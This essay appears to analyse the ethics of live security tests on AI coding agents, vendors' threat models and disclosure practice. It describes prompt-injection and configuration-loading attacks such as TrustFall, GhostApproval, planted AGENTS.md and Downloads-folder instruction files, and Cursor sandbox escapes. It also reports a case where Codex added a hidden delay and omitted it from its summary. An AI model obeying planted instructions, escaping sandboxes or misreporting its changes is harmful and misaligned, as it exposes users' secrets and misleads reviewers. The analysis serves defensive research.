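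### From benefit to permission

The knowledge gained from such a test protects many people only if somebody uses it. A demonstration can persuade a vendor that has ignored written warnings to act, and companies that read about AIR's skill may have tightened their rules. But Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch outside pages, and if the marketplace still carried AIR's skill, the experiment hadn't fixed even that case. Publishing a successful method also teaches it to criminals, although The Hacker News notes that they had already been using this one for months.

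Even if the benefits clearly outweigh the harm, that alone doesn't entitle researchers to impose the harm on people who haven't agreed to it. A surgeon may not take a patient's kidney without consent just because two others would benefit. Anyone defending live tests also has to explain when people may be used without being asked.

Defenders of such tests can find a precedent in the social sciences. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago, and found that applicants with names common among Black Americans received fewer replies. The employers hadn't consented, and asking them would have ruined the study. Many researchers accept such work because it takes only a few minutes of each employer's time and the public has a strong interest in the answer.

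American rules for research on people set similar conditions. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare and, where appropriate, participants receive an explanation afterwards. A private company may not be bound by these rules, but they are a reasonable standard for judging its work. AIR's experiment falls well short of that standard. Unlike a fictitious job application, it ran a program on other people's computers, and AIR could have learned most of what it reported in a less intrusive way. O'Reilly's test comes closer to meeting the standard because it was small and collected very little, but he too ran code on strangers' machines, and he misled everyone who consulted the catalogue's ranking.

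### Two precedents from 2021

The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, restates these ideas for computer security research as four principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent from participants, and it extends to people whom a study affects through their computers. Beneficence means assessing the likely harms and benefits, then reducing the harms and increasing the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who gains. Respect for law and public interest includes being open about methods and accountable for results. Two disputes over the software supply chain show how differently these principles can apply in practice.

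Alex Birsan, a security researcher, noticed that companies' published code often mentioned packages that existed only in their private registries. He uploaded packages with the same names to npm, PyPI and RubyGems to see whether companies' build tools would fetch his by mistake. Many did, often because his had a higher version number. In February 2021 he reported that this weakness, now known as dependency confusion, had let his code run inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal.

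Birsan's packages sent back the username, the machine's name and the folder where they were installed. With these details and the network address, a security team could identify the affected system. Birsan said that every organisation he targeted had permitted security tests, through a public bug bounty or a private agreement. Several paid him bounties, totalling more than $130,000.

Birsan does fairly well on respect for persons, because the companies had invited tests of their systems. But the individual developers whose usernames he collected hadn't agreed to anything, and his statement doesn't cover the registries or a stranger who might install a package by accident, though the packages' unusual names made such accidents unlikely. He does better on beneficence. Nobody outside a company could know how its build tools would choose between two packages, so a live test was the obvious way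 to find out, and the results let the companies fix a serious problem. The test also satisfies justice, because the companies that bore most of the burden received most of the benefit, although the registries had to host the packages and got less in return. He reported the flaw to the companies before he published his method, but hundreds of imitations still appeared on the registries within days, which offset some of the benefit to the public.

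The other dispute concerned Linux, the operating system that most servers run. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used invented names to send its maintainers small patches that fixed one fault and introduced another, to see whether reviewers would notice. They planned to point out the mistake as soon as a maintainer approved a flawed patch, and to supply a correct version so that the flaw never entered Linux. They didn't seek ethical approval beforehand because they didn't regard the work as research on people, and the university's ethics board later agreed that it wasn't.

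In April 2021, another member of the group sent patches of doubtful value. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, then stopped accepting contributions from the university and objected that the community did not want to be experimented on. The group said that the new patches came from a code-analysis tool and were unrelated to the study, but by then few maintainers were inclined to believe it. The university's computer science department suspended the research and began an inquiry into how it had been approved. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

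The study involved only a few patches, but it led volunteers to re-examine more than 400 earlier contributions from the university, most of which turned out to be sound. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored every flawed patch in the study. If the board is right, the experiment provides little support for the paper's claim that such patches get through. The sample was also too small to show how often they do.

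By the Menlo principles, the study did worst on respect for persons, because the researchers deceived the maintainers they were studying about both their identity and their purpose. The safeguard against merging a flawed patch protected Linux's users, which deserves some credit under beneficence, but it did nothing to protect the reviewers' time or their trust in contributors. The study also did poorly on justice, because those reviewers bore nearly all the burden and gained almost nothing. No one in charge of the project knew about the test, so nobody could stop it or account for it. The ethics board's decision shows how a formal definition can miss the problem, since the study used technical patches to test whether people would be fooled.

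AIR's experiment, like Birsan's, sent back a small piece of data to prove that code had run. Like Wu and Lu, AIR also deceived reviewers who hadn't invited a test, but it went further by running code on users' machines. Most of these users weren't technical, and they had little chance of seeing through the deception.

### Deceiving a company's own staff

An employer can authorise a test that deceives its staff, whereas AIR had no such authority over strangers. The employer's approval doesn't mean the employees have consented, though. It also covers only work, so it doesn't extend to personal phones or private accounts. In some countries, including Germany, workforce representatives may also have a legal say.

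A test that uses a cruel story can also damage employees' goodwill towards their employer. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent its staff a test email that falsely promised a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded and learned that they had failed the test. GoDaddy apologised after the story reached the press. A real criminal might well have sent the same message, but a company's security team needs the staff's cooperation afterwards.

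A single failed test is poor evidence that someone is careless, though managers are often tempted to discipline people for it. Suppose half the staff are careful and fall for 10% of such tests, while the other half are careless and fall for 30%. A quarter of the people who fail a given test will be careful. The testers have also worked hard to make the request look reasonable, and sometimes doing what it asks is part of the person's job. In Operation Pale Fire, for example, the developer who was fooled ran a recipe to reproduce a bug.

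People who are punished for mistakes also learn to hide them. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that staff reports were a practical way to detect new phishing campaigns, while the common practice of training people as soon as they clicked didn't make them more resistant. A developer who expects a reprimand for running a strange skill has a good reason to delete it and say nothing, which deprives the defenders of their earliest warning. It is safest for testers to report results to management by team or job type and keep names to themselves. Because managers can't forget names they have already seen, the rules of engagement should settle this before the test.

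Testers owe everyone they deceived an explanation soon after the test, and should speak privately with those who ran the payload before telling their colleagues. The explanation should cover what was false, why the employer allowed it, what the testers recorded and when they will delete it. Testers should also confirm that they have removed anything they installed. They should ask what the employee noticed, because someone who hesitated but went ahead can often say which detail persuaded them, and logs won't show this. If the test relied on an employee's trust in a particular colleague, that colleague needs an explanation too.

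### Tests that need less deception

Several methods answer part of the same question with more consent. Each sacrifices some realism, though not always the part that matters.

| Method | Who agrees beforehand | What it can show | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private registry | The employer | Whether build tools fetch a planted package, the harness starts it and defenders notice | The public registry's checks, and the choices of strangers |
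| Test agreed with a marketplace's operators | The operators, but not each reviewer | Whether reviewers catch a flawed submission | Marketplaces with weak review may decline to take part |
| Volunteer group | Every participant | Whether people install a skill and approve what it asks for | Volunteers are probably more alert than most users |
| Imitation marketplace | Every participant | How stars, download counts and scan results affect a choice | Real work and real consequences |
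| Observation of existing skills | Nobody, if the data are public | How far malicious skills spread and how long they survive | Attacks that reviewers stopped, and any control over conditions |

A company that wants to protect its own build servers loses little by testing on a private registry. Birsan asked whether a company's tools would install a public package instead of a private one, and a company can test that with two registries of its own. The test would leave out the public registry's checks, but the company probably shouldn't rely on those anyway.

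Review by people outside the company is harder to test. If Wu and Lu had approached a few senior Linux maintainers first, those maintainers could have set limits, kept the patches from being merged and stopped the study when it caused trouble, all without the reviewers knowing. This would still have deceived volunteers, and a project's leaders don't have an employer's authority over them. The project could ask its reviewers once a year whether they accept occasional tests and leave out those who don't. A marketplace could do the same, then plant enough flawed submissions to estimate how often reviewers catch them, which AIR couldn't do with a single submission.

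Researchers who test volunteers can preserve some of the surprise by delaying the test. Participants might agree in January to be offered one harmless test skill during the year, without being told when or what it will look like. By June most will have stopped thinking about it. People who volunteer for a security study are unlikely to be typical, though, and the designers and salespeople who answered AIR's advertisement are among the least likely to sign up. Paying participants and recruiting them through their ordinary work, with no mention of security in the invitation, would bring in more of them, but the consent form would still have to describe the test before they agree.

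## When unsafe configuration loading counts as a vulnerability

A developer who opens a cloned repository in a coding agent usually sees only a trust prompt. When someone reports a problem, the vendor often decides whether to fix it or close the report based on what it thinks the developer agrees to by accepting that prompt.

### Four labels

Suppose a harness starts a program that a stranger's repository names. Depending on the circumstances, this could deserve any of four labels.

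- A vulnerability is the failure of a limit that the product is supposed to enforce. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let a repository's MCP servers start before the trust prompt appeared.
- An insecure default leaves people exposed unless they change a setting, even though the product works as documented.
- A misleading interface asks for approval but gives the user a false or badly incomplete account of what she is approving.
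- An accepted risk is one that the vendor knows about and has decided to leave for users to manage.

Vendors usually fix a vulnerability and often obtain a CVE for it, a public identifier that scanners and administrators use to track the flaw. A flaw labelled an insecure default can do just as much damage, but an administrator who relies on CVEs may never hear of it. The labels also overlap, since a misleading interface can be bad enough to count as a vulnerability. Vendors choose a label by referring to their threat model, which describes the attackers and situations the product is meant to withstand.

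### The argument from the trust prompt

Vendors who decline reports about configuration loading tend to rely on the same argument.

1. The harness asks the user whether she trusts a folder before the agent works in it.
2. Trusting a folder includes trusting its configuration, and so the programs that the configuration starts.
3. Whatever the configuration starts after she accepts is therefore something she has authorised.

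This argument has merit. A developer who builds or tests a project already runs its code with her own privileges, often through scripts she hasn't read, and build tools have worked this way for decades. A vendor that promised to protect her from a project she had decided to trust would have to tell good code from bad, which nobody can do reliably. The rule is also easy to apply, because researchers know to report anything that runs before she decides whether to trust the project.

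Researchers object to the claim that trust in a folder extends to its configuration, arguing that consent requires knowing what will run. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, since hardly anyone reads all the code they run. A reasonable version would require users to know roughly what kind of thing will happen and how far its effects can reach. Similarly, a patient can agree to an operation without knowing which instruments the surgeon will use, but hasn't agreed to one if told to expect an examination.

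That version fits coding agents well, because people open projects in them for different reasons. Someone who runs a project's installer expects its code to run, but a person who asks an agent to explain an unfamiliar repository, perhaps to find out whether it is safe, may think the agent will only read it.

### TrustFall and the four prompts

TrustFall is a good test of both arguments because, on a developer's machine, nothing in it happens before the user answers the trust prompt. Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa AI built a repository with two small configuration files. One defined an MCP server and the other approved it, so the separate approval prompt for servers never appeared. The server started as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, with all the privileges of her account. It could read her keys and other projects as well as the folder she had opened.

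Utevsky examined Claude Code 2.1.129 in the most detail, then found that three other command-line agents also started a project's servers once the user accepted a prompt. Their prompts varied widely in how much they disclosed.

| Agent | Did the prompt mention MCP servers? | Did it list them? | Answer selected in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
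| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

The demonstration only opened a calculator on a developer's machine. Adversa AI inferred its claim of "full machine compromise" from the server's privileges, and the inference is sound because nothing confined the process.

Claude Code's prompt disclosed more before version 2.1. It included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and it let the user trust the folder while leaving the servers off. The prompt that Utevsky tested reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", followed by a statement that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Adversa AI complains that the new prompt no longer mentions code execution, but it does include the word "execute". The firm is right about "here", though, because a user would reasonably expect the effects to stay inside the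 folder, and a server can act outside it.

Gemini CLI's users were the best informed of the four groups, so on the researchers' own argument their consent was worth the most. It was still limited, because the author of a repository chooses the servers' names and can give a hostile one a dull name. Adversa AI considers all four agents equally exposed, which is true of what happens after the user accepts but not of how well she understood the question. (Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI, according to Help Net Security, so the most informative prompt of the four belongs to a product on its way out.)

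Adversa AI says that whether users make an informed decision is "not a close question". It bases this on the wording of the prompts and reports no test with users. A cheap test would be to show each prompt to a few dozen developers and ask what will start if they accept. The firm is probably right about the two generic prompts, but nobody knows how many people read the better ones.

### Anthropic's reply

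Anthropic's security team reviewed the report and declined it as outside its threat model. Appendix C of the report gives Anthropic's three-part reply in Adversa AI's words.

Anthropic considers the trust prompt the security boundary for all of a project's configuration. A user who accepts it consents to everything in that configuration, including the MCP servers and the settings that approve them. Anthropic also distinguished TrustFall from the flaw it had fixed in October 2025, which violated the boundary because servers ran before the prompt. In TrustFall they ran after it, as the design intends.

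The third part responds to Adversa AI's charge that Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. If a project's settings try to turn on the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with refusal selected by default. It shows no such warning for a setting that approves MCP servers. Adversa AI considers this backwards, because the mode only lets the agent's built-in tools run without prompts, and they still run only when the model calls them, while a server can be any program and starts immediately. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces. In its view, the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one surface and doesn't imply that a boundary is missing on the other.

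Anthropic's point is logically sound, since an extra warning about one setting doesn't prove that another setting is unprotected. One possible reason for the difference is that the mode that skips prompts removes a check on everything the agent reads later, including web pages unrelated to the trusted folder, whereas a project's server is part of the folder. But the red warning weakens the claim that accepting the folder means consenting to its entire configuration, since that consent would make Claude Code's second prompt about one setting unnecessary.

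Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can decide what to call a vulnerability, and argues only that users aren't making an informed choice. Much of the dispute therefore disappears once vulnerabilities are distinguished from misleading interfaces and insecure defaults. TrustFall isn't a vulnerability under Anthropic's threat model, but Claude Code's prompt was misleading, and the insecure default of preselecting "trust" made it worse. Adversa AI's main remedy, barring a project from approving its own servers, would work whether or not anyone read the prompt. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* also raises the question of whether uninformed consent is legal consent, but a court might judge that by quite different standards from a vendor's security team.

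Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124* describes a flaw in Cursor's desktop editor, which before version 3.0.0 could run hooks from a project's settings without asking for separate approval. Cursor fixed this as a vulnerability, although Anthropic calls similar behaviour working as designed. The difference is that in Cursor the agent itself could create the file that defined the hooks, so a hostile hook might appear long after the user had accepted the folder and help an attack escape the sandbox.

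### Build servers, where nobody sees a prompt

Claude Code shows no trust prompt on a build server, so an argument that relies on the user's answer to that prompt does not apply there.

Adversa AI tested this with Anthropic's official GitHub action, a packaged step that teams add to their automated workflows. The action approves a project's MCP servers automatically, so a repository needs only the file that defines a server for that server to start. In the firm's own repository, the server sent the build machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an address the firm had chosen. On a public project, a stranger could add such a file in a pull request (a proposed change), and the server would start if the team's workflow ran the action on that pull request.

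One could reply that the engineer who set up the workflow consented on everyone's behalf. This has some merit, because build servers already run strangers' code when they test proposed changes, and teams manage the risk by keeping valuable secrets out of those runs. By default, GitHub withholds stored secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from an outsider's fork. How much an attacker could steal therefore depends a good deal on how the team has set up its workflows, and Adversa AI's test in its own repository can't show how many teams have set them up badly.

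But the engineer agreed months in advance to content that didn't yet exist, from people she had never heard of. Her consent would be meaningful if she knew that the agent would start any program the change named, and if she had limited the damage such a program could do. She may well have thought that an agent asked to comment on a change would only read it. Anthropic advises using a bare start on build servers, but its own action turned on a project's MCP servers. That default is insecure, and it is more serious than the preselected answer on a laptop because nobody gets a chance to refuse before the servers start.

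### GhostApproval: approving one file and changing another

The user in TrustFall got too little information, while the user in Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, was sometimes given wrong information. Wiz is a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, and Google made one of the six products Wiz tested.

The attack uses a symbolic link, a folder entry that looks like a file but points to another file elsewhere. In Wiz's repository, a link that looked like an ordinary project settings file pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that may log in to the machine. When the developer asked the agent to set up the project, the agent followed the project's instructions to edit the settings file. The edit changed the sensitive file instead, and the attacker could then log in.

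The trick is decades old, and all six agents followed the link. They differed in what the user saw.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request to approve an edit to the link's name | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's name | Fixed it, with a CVE |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request with the link's path | Fixed it and was considering a CVE |
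| Amazon Q Developer | A chance to undo the edit after it had happened | Fixed it, with a CVE |
| Windsurf | Buttons to accept or reject, after the edit had happened | Acknowledged the report |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report |

Wiz groups two different failures into one pattern. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity waited for the user's answer but misinformed her about what she was being asked to approve. Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment changed the file before she could object, so an accurate dialog wouldn't have helped. Wiz lists Windsurf and Augment as "in progress", although neither vendor had given Wiz an update.

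Anthropic said of the Claude Code case, "This falls outside our current threat model." The company pointed out that the user must confirm that she trusts the directory before the session starts, and that in Wiz's scenario she then approves the edit.

Having two approvals doesn't make the argument twice as strong. The edit has its own dialog because trusting the folder doesn't settle every later question, and in that dialog the user approved a change to a project settings file, not to the list of people who can log in to her computer. In TrustFall, a vendor can at least say that she gave a general permission and could have asked what it involved, but here she gave permission for a specific change and the agent made a different one.

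A better defence of Anthropic's position applies only to users with ordinary settings. If such a user has trusted a hostile folder, its author could start a program through an MCP server, so he would gain little by deceiving her about an edit. But a vendor can't use a weakness in one protection to excuse a weakness in another. An employer may have barred projects from starting servers, and its developers would still depend on the dialog to be accurate.

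Three of the six vendors fixed the problem, which is half, though Wiz calls them a majority. Wiz also argues that the agents had noticed the danger, because their visible reasoning sometimes identified the file's real target while the dialog didn't mention it. This evidence is a little unclear, since the post attributes the same sentence, about a shell configuration file, to both Claude Code and Augment. For Claude Code, it also quotes a different sentence that identifies the link. The argument doesn't depend on either quotation, because ordinary code in a harness can check where a link leads before asking the user anything.

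### The dispute over version 2.1.32

Wiz's post says that current versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.173, warn users before an edit passes through a link to a sensitive file. Wiz asked whether its report had led to the change and was told that Anthropic declined to comment. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning came from an internal review and had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. Anthropic also said that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply from its system for handling reports.

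If that is right, Anthropic deserves credit for finding the problem first. But Wiz lists the affected version as 2.1.42, which is later than 2.1.32 and so should have shown the warning. Wiz's screenshot shows a request that mentions only the link's name.

The post includes Anthropic's statement but doesn't resolve the conflict. The early warning may have covered only some files or some kinds of edit, or a later update may have broken it. Wiz may also have taken its screenshot from an older version but listed the one that was current when it wrote its report. Anyone who still has the old versions could probably settle the matter in an afternoon by running the same repository on 2.1.31, 2.1.32, 2.1.42 and 2.1.173.

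Anthropic's first reply is also puzzling. If the warning had already shipped, the obvious answer to Wiz was that the problem no longer existed, but Anthropic said it was outside the threat model. Perhaps the person who handled the report didn't know about the change. Either way, Anthropic's engineers thought the warning worth adding, while its security team declined to call its absence a vulnerability. These positions are compatible, because a company can improve something it had no obligation to improve. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a fix that the vendor has conceded there was a vulnerability.

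### When the attacker's code is already running

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a case in which the vendor's refusal looks right. NVIDIA's red team wrote a malicious software library and used it in a small program. A developer asked OpenAI's Codex to change a greeting in the program. While Codex worked in an isolated environment, the library ran as part of the build and created an instruction file there. Codex followed the file's instructions, added a five-minute delay to the program and did not mention the delay in its summary.

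OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the delay in the diff. NVIDIA answered that an attack that uses an AI agent can adapt to its surroundings and that manual review has limits. In August 2025, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing access to models already allowed, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker's code was already running.

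The library could have edited the program directly, without Codex, and a reviewer who read the code would have seen the delay just as easily. Codex added a misleading summary, which matters to teams that approve changes based on the summary alone. That is a good reason to treat summaries as unreliable, but it does little to justify calling the loading of instruction files a vulnerability. NVIDIA describes a single demonstration, which doesn't show how often Codex would have followed the instructions.

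OpenAI's reasoning applies only while the attacker gains nothing important. If the library had been confined to an environment without secrets, and the planted file had led an agent elsewhere to use a credential the library couldn't reach, the attack would have crossed a security boundary, even though it began with a compromised dependency.

### Trust that came before the file

The argument from the trust prompt also assumes that a folder's contents are already there when the user accepts it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a case in which the contents arrived later. Forever Security, a firm that monitors AI agents on company computers, found a malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. A website can save a file there without asking the user, and Codex treats the folder as trusted once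 the user has worked in it.

In Forever's tests, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the firm ran the real malicious package only once, on an isolated machine. Codex first changed its own settings, and the change affected every later session on the computer. Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. This file contained instructions to make a settings change that would send the user's login token to their server, and Claude Code followed them about half the time.

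A user who trusted her Downloads folder may have been right about everything in it at the time, but she can't have consented to a file that a website put there months later. A cloned repository has a milder form of the same problem. Its contents change whenever she fetches an update, but she has some idea of who can change them, whereas anyone with a website can add files to a Downloads folder.

Vendors do accept this reasoning when the approved version is explicit. In September, Help Net Security reported that AIR had found a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI install plugins. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a reviewed version, but the agents didn't check that they had fetched that version, so an attacker could substitute another. GitHub blocks the form of the attack that affects the first three agents, but some other code hosts don't. Anthropic and OpenAI patched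 the flaw. Nobody seems to have argued that trusting the plugin also meant trusting its replacement.

### Reports that vendors refused and then accepted

Cursor gave two different answers to the same report, though a vendor with a clear threat model should answer even similar reports alike. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that Cato AI Labs, the research group of a network security company, found in Cursor's sandbox. The sandbox lets the agent run commands without asking, provided they can write only inside the project. One flaw let the agent choose a different folder to write in. The other let it write through a symbolic link when the sandbox couldn't work out where the link led. In both cases, text planted in a web page or in data from an MCP server could steer the agent into overwriting the sandbox program, and later commands then ran without restrictions.

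According to Ravia, Cursor rejected the report because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, even well-known ones. Cato took the report to Cursor's security team, which reopened it, and Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0. *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms the flaw in the choice of folder and that the user only had to make an ordinary request.

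The rejection seems to have turned on where the hostile text came from. That was the wrong thing to ask, because a sandbox is supposed to hold whatever the agent has read. Trust in the folder was also irrelevant, since the text came from outside it and the user hadn't approved anything that resembled the result. Whichever definition one prefers, this was a vulnerability. (Cato and Wiz both claim CVE-2026-50549 for their symbolic link attacks on Cursor. Wiz's attack needed the user to accept a change and Cato's didn't, so Cursor may have given one identifier to two related problems.)

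The most awkward pair of decisions concerns Anthropic. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the web browsers built into five AI tools. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, a page stored in a project could read files across the disk in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop after the developer clicked a link the assistant offered. VS Code and Claude Desktop were supposed to confine such a page to its project folder, but the check didn't cover background scripts the page started. Codex had no such check. On Forever's own machine, the attack collected login keys and other secrets and sent them out.

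Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports, citing the trust prompt, while OpenAI hadn't replied. Anthropic declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day. The accepted report was probably about the flaw described in Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*. In that attack too, a page in a cloned repository escaped its restrictions and read files elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity and fixed it.

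Both attacks start from a project that the user has opened, so the trust prompt can't explain why one counts as a vulnerability and the other doesn't. Noma may have shown more clearly which protections it had bypassed, or two people may have judged the reports differently. Accepting both looks right, at least for Claude Desktop, because confining a page to its folder implies that trusting the folder doesn't give access to the rest of the disk. VS Code had the same kind of check, which makes Microsoft's refusal hard to defend on these grounds. Codex is a less obvious case because it had no folder check to bypass, but few people would expect a preview of a report to read their login keys.

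Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, notes that Forever's report is also advertising, since the firm sells monitoring for AI agents, but finds the technical details well documented. Gal Weizman, who wrote the research, made a broader claim to Help Net Security. He said developers always accept the trust prompt because the agent is unusable unless they do, so the prompt gives them "zero protection". That goes too far, because the prompt holds back a project's servers until the user answers, and someone who opened the wrong folder can still leave. But he has identified a second condition for consent. Besides enough information, users need a real opportunity to say no. Claude Code's old prompt met this condition better than its replacement because users could refuse the servers and still use the agent.

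### Questions that sort most cases

A tester can classify most findings by asking five questions, and the answers help a vendor more than a claim that the problem is "critical".

1. Did anything harmful happen before the user could refuse? If so, it is a vulnerability. This includes edits that she can only undo afterwards.
2. Did the attack break a limit that the product claims to enforce, such as a sandbox? That is also a vulnerability, whoever wrote the hostile text and whatever the user thought of the folder.
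3. Did the product do something other than what the user approved? Then the interface was misleading, and the vendor should treat it as a vulnerability, because the approval no longer protects her. A file that arrived after she trusted the folder belongs here too.
4. Could she tell what kind of program would start and what it could reach, and refuse it without giving up the agent? If not, the product has a misleading interface or an insecure default, even if everything works as documented. On a build server, this question applies to the engineer who set up the workflow.
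5. Could the attacker already have done the same damage without the agent? If so, the vendor can reasonably accept the risk, provided that it says so publicly.

The answers to the last two questions can conflict. A hostile project can usually do harm once a developer builds it, so a vendor could answer yes to the fifth question for almost any attack on configuration and never fix a prompt. The vendor should compare the attack with what the attacker could otherwise do to that particular user, given what she had chosen to run. A server that starts early adds little if she was about to build the project anyway, but if she opened it only to ask whether it was safe, the server runs code she had not chosen to run.

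## How findings are reported to one vendor or several

Once a tester has worked out what kind of problem she has found, she has to report it to someone who can fix it, preferably before an attacker learns of it. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which she reports the flaw privately, then publishes it after a fix or on a date agreed with the vendor or announced in advance.

### From report to publication

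One of the GhostApproval reports, on Amazon Q Developer, went through every step of this process. Wiz sent it to Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 5 March 2026, and AWS acknowledged it the next day, which confirmed only that it had arrived. The next step is triage. The vendor's security staff try to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is, and pass it to the engineers responsible for that code. Many reports about agents stop at triage. Anthropic closed its GhostApproval report one day after Wiz sent it.

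If the vendor accepts the report, both sides keep it secret while the engineers work on a fix, a period called the embargo. AWS released its fix on 27 May, and on 23 June it assigned a CVE so that scanners could find unpatched copies. It also issued an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and what customers should do. Wiz published its research on 8 July, 125 days after the report.

Vendors often reserve a CVE early so that they can publish the fix, the advisory and the identifier on the same day. AWS's customers, however, waited nearly four weeks for the identifier, though the delay mattered less than usual because the affected component updates itself on most machines.

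Researchers do well to set a publication date at the start, since a vendor could otherwise prolong an embargo by not replying. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days to acknowledge the GhostApproval report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors coordinate, normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor.

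### What a report on an agent has to contain

An ordinary report names the product and version, lists the steps that reproduce the flaw, and explains what an attacker would gain. A report on an agent also needs the details required to retest it, such as the model and harness versions and the permission settings. It should state whether the user had already trusted the folder and which approval prompts the user saw, because vendors often accept or reject a report based on these facts.

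The vendor also needs to know whether the attack depends on the model. If the harness starts a hostile program by itself, one clean run is enough to demonstrate the attack. If the model has to follow a planted instruction, the report should give the number of attempts and successes. If the attack works 20% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has a 51% chance of seeing only failures and may close the report. The tester can help by noting that she would need 14 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

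A good summary might read: "In 14 of 20 new sessions, with default settings and a folder the user had just trusted, a file in the repository caused the agent to send a dummy key to our server. The approval dialog did not show the destination." With 20 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. That is still enough to make a later retest informative, because even if the attack worked only 20% of the time, it would fail 20 times in a row against an unchanged product in only about 1% of retests.

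### Whether there is anyone to tell

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh paper that appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference, examined how AI companies accept reports of flaws. The researchers took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each company's reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites list security contacts, through search engines and on the company's own site.

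The researchers found no public way to report a flaw, not even an email address, for 96 of the 264 companies (36%). The paper's abstract describes these companies more loosely as having "no established policy". Another 21 companies offered only a contact address or something similar, and counting them would raise the figure to 44%. The 36% may be slightly too high, since two of the websites were inaccessible and the researchers could have overlooked some addresses, though a tester would probably have overlooked them too. Of the 264 companies, 40% ran a bounty and 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying for them.

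Only 8% of the companies that develop their own models had no disclosure channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine-learning platforms. This is fairly reassuring for someone who finds a flaw in a well-known coding agent. The figures are less helpful for the rest of the agent supply chain, because Gartner's lists cover companies, while many skills and MCP servers come from individuals who may never have thought about security reports.

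Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies included or excluded particular kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Times included | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
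| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies said they excluded problems with no demonstrable security impact, and seven said they considered the behaviour expected. Five objected that such results were hard to reproduce, which is another reason to include a success rate. The numbers are small, but companies accept problems more readily when their policies define them by the protection that failed. A tester would do better to report that an outsider could read a key outside the project than to report "a prompt injection". This is an inference from the wording of policies, since the study didn't track the outcomes of individual reports.

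A vendor whose disclosure policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but Cursor had already fixed a flaw that began with a prompt injection. However, 67% of the policies that did mention AI contained some kind of safe harbour to protect researchers, compared with 18% of the others.

Sometimes it is hard to decide which of several companies to report a finding to. The vendor of a harness can stop it from starting a program too early, but if the model follows text that it should have ignored, the model's provider may need to know as well. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on someone else's model either forward such reports to its provider or disclose which model they use, so that researchers can contact the provider themselves.

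### How long fixes take

Some researchers publish enough dates to calculate how long a vendor took to respond. The security company Check Point did so for three flaws in Claude Code, and Wiz did so for GhostApproval. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) gives the dates for a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

| Report | Vendor | Days from report to fix |
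|---|---|---|
| Check Point's first report on Claude Code | Anthropic | 36 |
| Check Point's second report | Anthropic | 19 |
| Check Point's third report | Anthropic | 61 |
| GhostApproval in Antigravity | Google | 85 |
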